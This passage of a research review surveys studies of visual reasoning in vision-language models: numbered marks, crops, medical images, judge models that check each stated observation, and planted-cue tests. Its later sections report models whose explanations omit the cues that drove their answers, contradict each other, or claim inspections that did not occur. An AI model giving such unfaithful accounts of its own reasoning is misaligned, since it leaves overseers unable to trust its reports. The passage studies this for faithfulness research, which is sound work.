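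Models that place their own marks get less consistent results. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), marking objects raised the share of exact counts from 25.2% to 43.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 32.2% to 35.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Qwen's average error rose from 6.1 to 12.5 objects. About two thirds of each model's marks were on target, but Qwen marked the same object twice far more often.

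### Models that can't link a number to its object

Prompting with marked images assumes that the model can interpret the marks, and in 2023 most models could not. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *List Items One by One*, divide the skill into three parts: reading the numbers, recognising the objects, and linking each number to the right object. They found that LLaVA-1.5, an open model, could do the first two fairly well but not the third. Its attention fell on the numbers and the objects near them, but when they asked it to name seven numbered items in a photograph of a vase, it listed more than seven and kept repeating the vase in new positions.

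They suspected that the training data contained too few marked images. To check, they trained a classifier to recognise such images, ran it on two datasets used to train LLaVA models, and looked through the 2,000 highest-scoring images in each. They found 12 marked images among 595,000 in one dataset and 86 among 558,000 in the other.

To create training data, researchers used a segmentation model to number objects in COCO photographs and had GPT-4V describe every numbered item in order. GPT-4V made mistakes, sometimes attaching a number to a distant object that was easier to describe, so they changed its instructions and gave it a few examples written by people. After training on 10,000 images with correct lists, LLaVA-1.5 named numbered objects more accurately than GPT-4V did without examples.

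The trained model, SoM-LLaVA, also improved on general tests, and most of this improvement did not require marks on the test images. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about pictures, the 13-billion-parameter version rose from 70.7 to 75.3 with unmarked images and scored 73.3 with marked ones. Across five general tests, adding marks to the images raised three scores slightly and lowered two. Yan and colleagues conclude that listing numbered items teaches a model finer distinctions between objects. A model can therefore become more accurate by training with marks while gaining little from marks on the test images.

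The effect of marks on accuracy still varies a good deal among later open models. Frisoni and colleagues tested three open models on three sets of questions about photographs, using 1,000 images from each set. They compared plain images, Set-of-Mark images and their own Graph-of-Mark images, which add arrows for the relations between objects. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (%) with the plain image, with Set-of-Mark, and with numbered objects plus labelled arrows.

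| Model | GQA | VQAv1 | VQAv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.2 / 56.9 / 61.2 | 64.3 / 63.8 / 71.2 | 59.9 / 59.0 / 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 61.6 / 61.8 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 65.4 / 81.1 | 73.8 / 68.6 / 80.1 |
| LlamaV-o1 11B | 60.2 / 62.0 / 65.0 | 75.3 / 72.8 / 83.2 | 75.1 / 75.5 / 83.6 |

Set-of-Mark raised accuracy in four of the nine cases, by at most 1.8 points, and lowered it in the other five. The largest loss was 12.3 points, for Qwen2.5-VL on VQAv1. The overlaid numbers probably did not cause that loss, because outlines and coloured fills alone lowered the score to 65.2%. Frisoni and colleagues also report that Qwen often referred to the wrong regions.

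Labelled arrows helped in all nine cases. Much of Qwen's gain came from the labels, which state relations the model would otherwise have to work out. On VQAv1, Qwen scored 78.1% with unlabelled arrows between numbered objects, about the same as with the plain image, and 81.1% when the arrows had labels such as "left of". Some of the advantage may also come from less cluttered images, if the Set-of-Mark images kept the irrelevant objects that Graph-of-Mark leaves out. The benefit was greatest with 3 to 10 objects and 4 to 16 relations, and adding more marks reduced it.

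These results don't contradict the counting study, because numbered marks help when a model has to keep track of many similar things. A question about the colour of a bus doesn't require that, so the marks mostly cover parts of the photograph. The drawing style probably matters too, as it did in the tests by Feng and colleagues.

### Crops and damaged images

Real images are often blurred or noisy, and a model that picks the wrong region as a result may also answer wrongly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, using the two-turn cropping method of Shao and colleagues. The basic version of that method uses no detector or numbered marks, so the study applies to marked images only by analogy.

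They ran two models, LLaVA-1.5 and VisCoT, with and without the crop. The questions came from four datasets: bird photographs, scanned receipts, documents and pictures containing text. They damaged the images in 12 ways. Eight were ordinary faults such as noise, blur and low contrast, and four were attacks, which are small changes to the pixels calculated to mislead the image encoder. Two models, four datasets and 12 kinds of damage make 96 comparisons. For each one they computed a relative drop:

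drop = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on damaged images) / accuracy on clean images

On the bird photographs, LLaVA-1.5 with the crop scored 76% on clean images and 66% on images with added Gaussian noise, a relative drop of 13.2%. Without the crop, its score rose from 58% on clean images to 64% on noisy ones, a relative gain of 10.3%. By this measure, the crop made the model less robust to noise, but accuracy on the noisy images was still slightly higher with the crop than without it.

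The same pattern holds overall. The average relative drop in accuracy was 26.3% with the crop and 18.6% without it. The crop version had the larger drop in 70 of the 96 comparisons, but it was more accurate on damaged images in 79. The averages are approximate because the published figures don't fully agree with each other. For receipts under zoom blur, for example, the listed drop is 90.9%, but the listed accuracies of 33% and 30% give a drop of 9.1%.

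Xu and colleagues argue that the damage does harm twice, first to the predicted box and then to the crop. In support, they found that answers suffered more when the predicted boxes moved further from the correct ones. Another possible reason is that a model that relies on visual detail loses more accuracy when images are damaged, and LLaVA-1.5 without the crop may not use much of that detail. Its accuracy on bird photographs survived every kind of damage, and for 10 of the 12 kinds it was higher than on clean photographs. The accuracies are all even percentages, which suggests about 50 test images, so some of these rises amount to only a few answers.

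Xu and colleagues also used a detector, Grounding DINO, to search each image for regions that fit the question. The program cropped every region with a confidence above 0.4 and gave these crops to the model as well. Accuracy on damaged images rose by 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on documents. This part of the study is the closest to detector-marked prompting, although the model receives the regions as extra close-ups instead of numbers on the original image. In earlier tests by Shao and colleagues, random crops were on average hardly better than none, which makes it more likely that the detector's choice of regions mattered and not just the added pixels.

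### Where written steps help and where they hurt

Most of the evidence that written steps improve accuracy comes from text tasks, and the results on images are mixed. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 12 kinds of task, half mainly about perception and half mainly about reasoning. Fourteen were ordinary models, which answered each question once directly and once after being asked to think first. The other eight were reasoning models.

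For the ordinary models, written steps raised average performance by 6.1% in mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% in science. They lowered it by 4.8% in counting, 4.6% in visual grounding (finding the region that fits a description) and 3.3% on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. On logical and algorithmic puzzles, they tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

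The losses occur on the same tasks that people use marks for. A prompt that combines marks with step-by-step reasoning may therefore gain accuracy from one and lose it from the other. Few experiments separate the two. In one that does, Wang and Fu's breakdown of their UnAC method, most of the gain on mathematical questions came from the step-by-step checks, not the marks. Steps help most in mathematics, so that split probably would not hold for a spatial question, such as which cup is left of the laptop. On screenshots, Jahin and Parvez found that a prompt to work through the spatial relation raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by only 0.5 points, which was not significant. The model already named the relation correctly in its reasoning but then wrote the wrong coordinates.

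Jin and colleagues compared five open reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that training for longer reasoning brought only small gains overall, perhaps because developers had trained the reasoning models mostly on mathematics. The commercial Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much better, gaining 24.7% on algorithmic puzzles. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

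To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Jin and colleagues had another model split problems into smaller questions. Some required the image, such as whether two shapes in a diagram were similar, and others required only calculation or logic. Models scored about 20% lower on the questions that required the image, and those scores better predicted performance on the full problems. In the logic puzzles, more than 80% of the errors came from mistakes in reasoning about visual information.

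The paper's title refers to a pattern in the traces. Jin and colleagues cut each trace into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 label second thoughts about the image (visual reflection, such as "Let me double-check the image") and about the argument (verbal reflection). Verbal reflection rose until the middle of the trace and then fell, while visual reflection declined from start to finish.

A model can write that it will look again without using the image more, so Jin and colleagues also measured attention. In Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, the share of attention on the reasoning text rose as the trace grew, and the share on the image fell. Part of this shift is expected, because the text gets longer while the number of visual tokens stays the same. The measurement is consistent with later steps depending mainly on earlier ones, but it can't establish that they do.

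Jin and colleagues also tested the models on images with the crucial part hidden behind a mosaic. The traces then contained more reflection of both kinds, but the models rarely declined to answer. In one example, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in as it reasons, enlarged the hidden area, found no detail there and declined to answer. When the other models expressed doubt about the image, that doubt did not reliably affect their answers.

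### Medical images and region cues

Written steps seem to reduce accuracy most in medicine, where doctors have good reason to want an explanation with an answer. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions from five medical datasets, asking either for a word or short phrase or for step-by-step reasoning. All seven had lower average accuracy with steps. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.1% to 67.0%, and Hulu-Med, a model trained for medicine, fell from 76.4% to 62.1%. Only one of the 35 model-dataset pairs improved, by less than a tenth of a point. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, did better with steps on five non-medical tests.

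Wu and colleagues attribute this to weak perception. Signs of disease can be subtle, and if the model describes one wrongly, the rest of its reasoning builds on that error. The difference in prompts may also contribute if a model has learned in training to give short answers, particularly in the case of Hulu-Med.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the models information they might have failed to see. SLAKE, one of the five datasets, comes with boxes around the relevant regions. The researchers wrote the box coordinates into the prompt and drew nothing on the image, so they tested the effect of correct region information, not of visible marks. The boxes helped more when the model reasoned in steps. InternVL3 gained 7.0 points with steps and 4.3 without, and Hulu-Med gained 9.1 points with steps and nothing without. Direct answers were still more accurate for both of these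 models and for Lingshu, another medical model.

The second aid was an expert-level model's description of the image. The table gives accuracy (%) on SLAKE with neither aid and with both.

| Model | Direct, no aids | Steps, no aids | Direct, both aids | Steps, both aids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3 8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
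| Lingshu 7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med 7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

Wu and colleagues describe the first three results as a reversal, but a lead of 0.1 or 0.2 points is effectively a tie. Given good information about the image, three models no longer lost accuracy when they wrote out steps, but they didn't measurably gain any. An expert description may also contain the answer, in which case the model only has to copy it. Wrong boxes and descriptions lowered accuracy, so the models were using them.

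Wu and colleagues ran two tests similar to those of Xu and colleagues. As they blurred the images, accuracy fell faster with written steps than without. Accuracy also fell further with steps when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They saw this as a point in favour of the steps, arguing that direct answers lost less accuracy because the models could often guess from the question, which they call "pseudo-robustness". Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with crops and called it fragility. Both readings can be right, because a method that makes a model depend more on the image will also make it lose more accuracy when the image is bad. Anyone who wants explanations grounded in the image has to accept some of that loss.

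### Why better answers don't show that a trace is faithful

Suppose a researcher has 100 photographs like the one of the table, and a prompt with marks and written steps raises the number of right answers from 70 to 85. The model may have compared the positions of objects 1 and 3, as its trace describes. But the outlines may also have made the cups easier to recognise, or the list of numbers may have ruled out some wrong answers. In either case, the marks would account for the 15 extra right answers, and the comparison written in the trace might not have influenced them.

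Higher accuracy with marks does not necessarily mean that the model inspected the marked objects. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes SelfMark, a model that marks an image and then reads the marks to answer a question. Moving the marks to mirrored positions reduced accuracy in spatial planning, line tracing and two tests with detailed images to about the level without marks, but did not change accuracy in counting. Mirroring does not change the number of marks, so the model may have been counting marks instead of objects. In that case, an explanation that it inspected each marked object would be false, but it would sound plausible and the good score would seem to support it.

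A loss of accuracy doesn't prove a trace unfaithful either, because a faithful trace can record a mistake. If anything, the medical results suggest that written steps do affect answers, since text with no influence could not have made them worse. But the results don't show which sentences had the influence, and the different instructions alone could have changed the answers.

Accuracy is also an average over many questions, while a reader usually wants to know about one trace. In the example with 100 photographs, if the new prompt caused no new errors, the model would have got 70 of its 85 right answers without marks or steps. The comparison doesn't show whether anything in those 70 traces affected the answer.

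## Studies that check each stated observation against the image

The most direct way to find false statements in a trace is to compare each sentence with the image. Researchers have automated this by giving the image and the trace to a second model, called the judge. The judge classifies each sentence as a perception step or a reasoning step, then checks whether each perception step is true of the image.

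Two invented traces about the photograph of the table show how the results can differ from a score for final answers. Asked whether there are more cups than laptops, a model writes:

> Objects 1, 3 and 4 are cups. Object 2 is a laptop. There are more cups than laptops, so the answer is yes.

The answer is right, but object 4 is a phone. The model is then asked which cup is on the left for a person who sits behind the laptop and faces the camera:

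> Object 1 is to the left of the laptop in the picture. Object 3 is to its right. The cup on the person's left is object 1.

Both observations are true, but the person's left is the camera's right, so the answer should be 3. A test of final answers would pass the trace about the number of cups, despite its phone error, and fail the trace about the seated person. A judge would find one false perception step in the first and none in the second. Such mismatches are common. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which scores a model's steps as well as its answers, reports that sound reasoning with a wrong answer occurred more often than perfect reasoning.

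### Counting false observations

Uppaal and colleagues, who presented *Journey Before Destination* at the EACL conference in March 2026, turned this kind of check into a single number, the Unfaithful Perception Rate (UPR):

UPR = number of false perception sentences / number of perception sentences

Despite its name, the rate measures accuracy to the image. It pools all the sentences in a dataset, so the two traces above would score 1 out of 4, or 25%. The score depends on how a model divides its text into sentences. "Objects 1, 3 and 4 are cups" counts as one false sentence. If the model had written one sentence per object, two of the three would have been true and the rate would have been 1 out of 6.

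The judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, first describes the image, then labels every sentence of the trace. To test it, Uppaal and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer 300 questions about mathematics, science and natural images, and compared the judge's labels with those of two human raters. The traces averaged 5.7 sentences. One rater counted an average of 3.2 perception steps per trace and the other 3.4, and both found an average of 0.6 false perception steps.

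Uppaal and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly, and considered anything above 0.6 acceptable. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.93 for identifying perception steps and 0.69 for finding false ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, scored similarly (0.94 and 0.66), while the older LLaVA-NeXT scored 0.54 and 0.45. On the science questions, Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 0.56 for finding false steps.

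These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The human raters were authors of the paper, and the comparison used only the number of false steps in each trace. If a rater and the judge each flagged one sentence, they counted as agreeing even if they flagged different sentences. The chosen version of the correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that counted one extra false step in every trace would get the same score as one that counted correctly. The judge is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models than for deciding whether a particular sentence is false.

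### Correcting false sentences

Uppaal and colleagues also used a checker to repair traces, in a procedure they call self-reflection:

1. The model writes its reasoning.
2. A detector (here another language model, not one that finds objects) looks for the first false perception step.
3. The model receives the trace up to that point, with a note that the last sentence describes the image incorrectly, and rewrites that sentence. It gets up to three attempts.
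4. The model continues from the corrected sentence, and the detector checks the new text.

The repair was tested on four 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using three sets of multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on perception. The table shows results before and after the repair.

| Model | Questions | False perception steps (%) | Correct answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
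| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MMVP | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |

False steps fell by more than half in every case. Of the 5,532 sentences that the detector sent back, the model fixed 2,096 on the first attempt and another 1,219 on the second or third, but it failed to fix the remaining 2,217 (40%). Uppaal and colleagues think the model may lack the visual knowledge to describe the details in those sentences correctly.

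The detector was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the judge that measured the improvement was Claude 4 Sonnet. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that a test becomes circular when judges from one family both guide a model and grade it, and recommends an unrelated judge or a set of human ratings. That risk applies here. In a comparison of detectors, Claude 3.7 scored 97.8 out of 100 at finding false steps, while methods that read ThinkLite-VL's internal activity scored at most 25.4. Claude 4 Sonnet produced the answer key for this comparison, so the high score mainly shows that two Claude models agree.

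Another experiment partly answers this objection. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, ThinkLite-VL's rate of false steps on MMVP still fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, as measured by Claude, so the improvement doesn't depend on using Claude models for both detection and measurement. Although the traces became much more accurate, the share of correct answers fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. MMVP has only 300 questions, so this is a difference of nine answers and could be chance.

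The 9-point gain on HallusionBench is too large to dismiss as chance. The corrected observations might have led to better answers, but the gain could also come from the detector, a stronger model that sees the question and whose objections can reveal the answer. For example, if the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat and the model writes that she isn't, an objection to that sentence reveals that the answer is yes.

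A model is worse than an outside detector at checking its own statements about an image. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences on MMVP, the rate of false steps fell only from 8.4% to 6.5%. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, found a similar weakness in ten other open reasoning models. They took questions about everyday photographs that a model could otherwise answer, and began its reasoning with a false statement about the image. On average, the models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time, although the image was available throughout. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94%, so the interruption itself did little harm. When a written description replaced the photograph, recovery rose to 86%. When prompted to check their statements, the models also "corrected" true ones.

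### Spot-the-difference pairs

To check a stated observation, a judge needs to know what is in the image. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) paired COCO photographs with altered copies in which objects were recoloured, moved or removed, so the differences were known. A language model chose plausible edits, an image-editing program made them, and people rejected flawed results and described the changes. Of the 3,000 pairs, 2,000 have one difference and 1,000 have between two and five.

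The pairs also make it harder for a model to guess from language. A model that says the banana in a photograph is yellow may have looked at the banana or relied on what bananas are usually like. But it can't work out from general knowledge that a car is red in the left picture and cyan in the right one, so it has to compare the two.

The benchmark's six scores include Difference Sensitivity, which measures whether the model notices that the pictures differ, and Difference Quantity Recall, which measures whether it gets the number of differences exactly right. Two more scores cover the type of change and the category of object. A consistency score compares the model's answers to two questions: whether the pictures are the same, and whether they are different.

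For the last score, Difference Reasoning Faithfulness (DRF), the model states how many differences there are and then has to describe that many. GPT-4o compares its descriptions with the known edits:

DRF = number of described differences that match a real edit / number of described differences

In one example, a television and a microwave have disappeared from a kitchen and a bowl has changed colour. The model gives the correct number of differences, three, and identifies the missing microwave and the bowl's colour change. It scores 2/3 because it describes the television as changing from green to black. GPT-4o leniently counted the bowl as correct, although it changed from yellow to magenta and the model's answer was brown to pink.

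GLM-4.5V did best of the 12 models, scoring 92.5% on Difference Sensitivity and 58.3% on DRF. GPT-4o scored 82.0% and 39.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 42.8% and 29.5%. Lv and colleagues call the gap between the two scores "seeing but lying".

That phrase is too strong for these two numbers. Noticing that two pictures differ is easier than naming the difference, and a person who senses that something in a room has changed may honestly guess wrong about what it was. The prompt also encourages invention, because a model that overestimates the number of differences must describe some that don't exist. DRF measures whether the descriptions are true, so a low score shows that many are false, but not that the model had the correct information and misreported it.

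It is also somewhat unclear what the 92.5% means, because the paper defines Difference Sensitivity in two ways. The main text defines it as the rate of noticing any difference, while the appendix gives a formula for how close the model's count is to the true one. By that formula, the score could never be lower than the share of exactly correct counts, yet it is lower for five of the 12 models. The results fit the main text's definition better.

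The paired questions provide better evidence of a problem beyond perception. One model said yes when asked whether two photographs of a bedroom were the same, and called them identical. It also said yes when asked whether they were different, and explained that the mosquito net was green in one and purple in the other. At least one of these explanations can't reflect what the model had found in the pictures. GPT-4o contradicted itself in this way on pairs with a single difference 5.0% of the time when the pairs were easy and 22.8% when they were hard. The rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku were 16.5% on easy pairs and 37.5% on hard ones.

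Consistency is an imperfect measure because a model can be consistent while missing the differences between two pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B contradicted itself less often on hard pairs (12.2%) than on easy ones (23.0%), largely because it missed the differences, not because it was more careful. It labeled the pictures in the hard pairs as the same 90.1% of the time.

### Why the descriptions go wrong

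Lv and colleagues examined the internals of open models to find the cause and described two types of failure. In "perceptual blindness", little attention falls on the changed region and the answer is a guess. In "perception-reasoning dissociation", attention falls on the right region but the description of it is wrong. In one case, attention was concentrated on food items that had changed, yet the output described the pictures as identical.

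To separate the two, they compared attention with a token activation map, which shows how strongly the model's internal vector at each position in the image supports a word such as "purple". The two maps tended to overlap when a description was accurate. When a model described a purple bus that wasn't there, attention was broad but support for "purple" was scattered. However, the model may have attended to the food without extracting the detail that had changed, in which case the dissociation would still be a failure of perception.

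They also measured how attention changes as a model writes. In the early layers, much of the attention went to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the share on visual tokens fell as the reasoning grew longer. The share fell faster on mathematical questions, which have longer traces.

The other measurement concerns the residual stream, the vector for each token that passes from layer to layer. Each layer updates the vector x twice:

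x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

Both steps also rescale their input, which the formulas omit. Unlike attention, the feed-forward step works on each vector separately and draws on what the model learned in training.

Lv and colleagues compared the vectors from the "same" and "different" versions of a question. In their examples, the average similarity was about 0.99 when the model's answers were consistent and about 0.83 when they contradicted each other. Responses with contradictions also showed larger changes in the feed-forward steps, while the attention steps looked much alike in both groups. Lv and colleagues conclude that knowledge from training overrides weak visual evidence in the feed-forward steps. The measurements are consistent with that, but two contradictory replies contain different words, which alone would make the vectors less similar, so the divergence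 could be a result of the contradiction instead of its cause.

Their remedy, SAGE, changes the model's computation without further training:

- In the early layers, it raises attention to visual tokens by 10% and lowers attention to the system prompt by 10%. In later layers, the boost grows as visual attention declines.
- Where the attention and feed-forward updates disagree strongly, it scales the feed-forward update down to 90%.
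- Before each word, it hides the part of the image that stands out in both maps and computes the scores for possible next words again. Words whose scores are higher with the full image get a bonus of half the difference.

With SAGE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's DRF score rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, and its consistency score rose from 38.2 to 43.8. Most of the gain in DRF came from the bonus for words that depend on the image, since the other two changes together raised it only to 30.9%. Despite this progress, two thirds of the described differences were still false. Lv and colleagues also used the same benchmark to help choose the size of the bonus, which may have inflated the result. When they doubled the bonus, DRF fell to 25.6%, below the score without SAGE. Simply asking the model to revise its own answer also lowered DRF, to 27.7%.

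### When the judge is wrong

When a photograph has no list of known facts, the result depends on the judge's perception. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models diagnose faulty reasoning. GPT-5 planted one error in each of 1,997 reasoning traces, and human experts checked the results. About a third of the errors were visual, such as a misread label or a wrong count, and the rest involved logic, background knowledge or a misunderstanding of the question.

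Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of 12 models, picked the right one of these four error types 66.65% of the time when told that a trace contained an error. Human experts scored between 76% and 90%. When the models could also answer that there was no error, Gemini's score fell to 61.39% and Llama 4 Maverick's to 18.13%. Every trace contained an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a judge would reject a sound trace. Naming an error's type is also harder than flagging a false sentence, and newer models may do better.

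Judges tend to fail on questions they find difficult themselves. GPT-5.2 correctly answered 87.0% of the original questions for which it had diagnosed the planted error, and 71.5% of those for which it had not. A blurred numeral or hidden cup handle that misleads the model writing the trace may also mislead the judge, which would then mark a false sentence as true.

Judges also have preferences that have little to do with the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that they favour more informative answers while paying little attention to the image. In *VIABLE* (2026), which tests judges on assistance for visually impaired people, GPT-5.4 chose its own response over the reference answer in 94.2% of cases. These results come from comparing whole answers. If they also hold for single sentences, a judge would be more likely to pass a specific, confident description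 of object 3 than a vague one, whether or not it was true.

*VERDICT* (2026) uses three judges to score each step on visual support, logic and fit with the context. If they still disagree after considering each other's views, the method treats the step as unstable. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring if the judges are similar models that miss the same errors.

### Checking a numbered region

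Marks could make it easier for a judge to check an observation. If there are two cups on the table and only one is white, a judge checking "The cup is white" has to guess which cup the model meant. If the sentence is "Object 3 is a white cup", a program can look up mask 3, cut that region out of the original photograph, and ask the judge only whether it shows a white cup. For "object 1 is to the left of object 2", the program can compare the positions of the masks without a judge.

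Related methods already work this way. *CoT Referring* (2025) draws a proposed box on the image and asks GPT-4o whether it correctly marks the noun in question. The paper reports that GPT-4o was the best model for these yes-or-no checks, although it was not good at locating objects precisely. *Kestrel* (2026) uses SAM 3 to find the objects named in a claim and gives the checker outlines, boxes and enlarged crops as evidence. *R-CoV* (2026) has the model give coordinates for each object it has mentioned and describe each region separately, then looks for the object in that description. In a detector-marked prompt, the regions would be available from the start.

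Uppaal and colleagues tried adding box coordinates from Grounding DINO to their judge's prompt, but stopped because the boxes were too noisy. Their program searched the question for names of things to detect, and sometimes chose poor targets for an object detector, such as "direct labor" in a table of factory costs. Using box numbers cited by the model would avoid the need to extract names, but not the detector's other mistakes.

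In *OSReward* (2026), judges use screenshots to assess how well an agent carried out a computer task. Removing the red marker that showed where the agent had clicked did not reduce the judges' overall accuracy, though changes of this kind reversed 5% to 7% of individual verdicts. The result is only loosely comparable to findings on detector marks, because the red marker shows an action rather than labeling an object. None of these studies tested the same judge on traces with and without cited numbers.

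If the cup's number, 3, is drawn on a neighbouring object, the judge may also look at the wrong object and reject a true statement about the cup. Some statements don't refer to a marked region. To check "there are no other cups on the table", the judge has to search everything outside the masks, where any cup the detector missed would be.

### True statements that don't affect the answer

Even a judge that made no mistakes could establish only that the sentences were true. If an explanation compared the cups' positions accurately, its UPR would be zero even if the model had chosen its answer by picking the lowest number.

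Training can make a model's explanations match the image more often while making its decisions depend less on the evidence those explanations cite. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares four models before and after training on written explanations. On average, the share of explanations supported by the image rose from 61.5% to 79.3%. But the sensitivity of the models' decisions to changes in the visual evidence that the explanations relied on fell from 75.1% to 65.7%. Checking each sentence against the image would have detected the improvement but missed this drop.

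## Experiments that plant misleading marks and hints

A judge that compares a trace's sentences with the picture can't detect an influence that the trace leaves out. Planted cues, which researchers had already used on text-only models, can reveal such influences. Researchers add a cue that points to a wrong option and keep the question and evidence the same. If the model switches to that option, the cue is the likely reason, and the researchers can check whether the trace mentions it.

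On the photograph of the table, the experimenter could draw a star next to object 3 or write "I think the answer is 3" under the question. The cup to the left of the laptop is still object 1. The experimenter records whether the model answers 3 and whether its trace mentions the star or the sentence. Both records are necessary because a model that mentions the star may answer either 1 or 3.

### Thicker boxes and written hints

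In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) ran the first broad study of this kind on vision-language models. They used 100 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of visual tests. Each question asks which of two objects, marked with coloured boxes, is closer to the camera. In one, a red box marks a pillow and a blue box marks a desk, so the picture looks much like a detector-marked image.

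For each cue, they made one version of the question in which the cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, which they call the accuracy gap, measures how much the cue matters. The textual cues were a written hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. Their rough visual counterparts were a hint written on the image, a thicker line around one box, and a swap of the objects' left and right positions.

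To rule out chance, they counted the pairs that a model got right only when the cue helped (a) and the pairs that it got right only when the cue misled (b), and computed

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

If a is 20 and b is 5, the result is 9. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a cue with these counts would pass the test. For the cues that passed, GPT-4.1 read the traces from pairs in which the model had switched its answer in the cue's direction. GPT-4.1 sorted these traces by whether the model relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it.

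Four of the 12 models were trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. These four acknowledged relying on a cue much more often than the other eight, whose rate was effectively zero however large the accuracy gap. But they acknowledged visual cues less often than textual ones, and they hardly ever mentioned an object's left-right position or the thickness of a box, the cue in the table example. Some acknowledgments may have been missed, because two of the four were Gemini models, which wrote out their reasoning only on request, and a third was OpenAI's o4-mini, which shows outsiders only a summary of its reasoning.

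Many accuracy gaps were significant even when the prompt contained no examples that could have taught the models to follow the cue. Adding 25 worked examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer did not make the models acknowledge it more often.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable, as it would for a hint but not for the thickness of a box. In support, they cite two photo datasets with built-in biases. In Waterbirds, where the background often indicates whether the bird is a water bird or a land bird, models acknowledged relying on the background in 41% to 94% of cases. In CelebA, where blond hair is more common among the women, they acknowledged using gender to judge hair colour in at most 1%. However, the accuracy gap was never more than 10 points on CelebA, compared with up to 64 points on Waterbirds.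 Gender may not have affected the answer for most of the CelebA faces, in which case the models had no reliance on it to acknowledge.

Some traces argued for one answer and then gave the other. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. These reversals were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a reader could treat them as a warning sign even if the trace never mentions the cue. However, they were less common with visual cues.

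Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) found similar results in medicine. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, they made controlled changes to the text or image in questions about chest X-rays and scored the explanations of six models. On causal attribution, which measures whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer, commercial models scored 25.0% and open models 1.4%, although some open models gave equally accurate answers. The scores for clinical fidelity were much closer, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Textual cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did, and mentioning the cue did not ensure that an explanation was grounded in the image.

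Moll and colleagues compared their evaluator's scores with radiologists' judgments in a four-reader study. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for a third score, which rates how confident the explanation sounds. The large difference in attribution was therefore measured with the score that agreed most closely with the radiologists.

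### More errors with less silence

Models differ greatly in how often they mention a cue, and in November 2026 Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether frequent mentions are a sign of a more reliable model. They used four open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. In their main task, the model sees a scene of coloured polygons and has to name the colour of one. They also used COCO photographs with recoloured objects, and questions from the perception test BLINK about artistic style and visual similarity.

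They call an answer a targeted error if the model chooses the wrong option that the cue endorses. A silent failure is a targeted error with an explanation that mentions none of the planted cues. Any other answer counts as resistance, even if it is wrong. An explicit rejection of a cue counts as acknowledgment, but merely repeating the endorsed answer does not. The two error rates are related as follows:

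silent failure rate = targeted error rate × share of targeted errors that mention no cue

The silent failure rate can fall either because the model follows the cue less often or because it follows the cue just as often but mentions it more.

Qwen2.5-VL answered 50 of 100 polygon scenes correctly without a cue. Rahimiakbar and colleagues retested the model on these 50 with a misleading mark, and then with the mark plus a sentence supporting the same wrong colour.

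| Outcome | Mark only | Mark and text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the endorsement, mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Followed the endorsement, mentioned no cue | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
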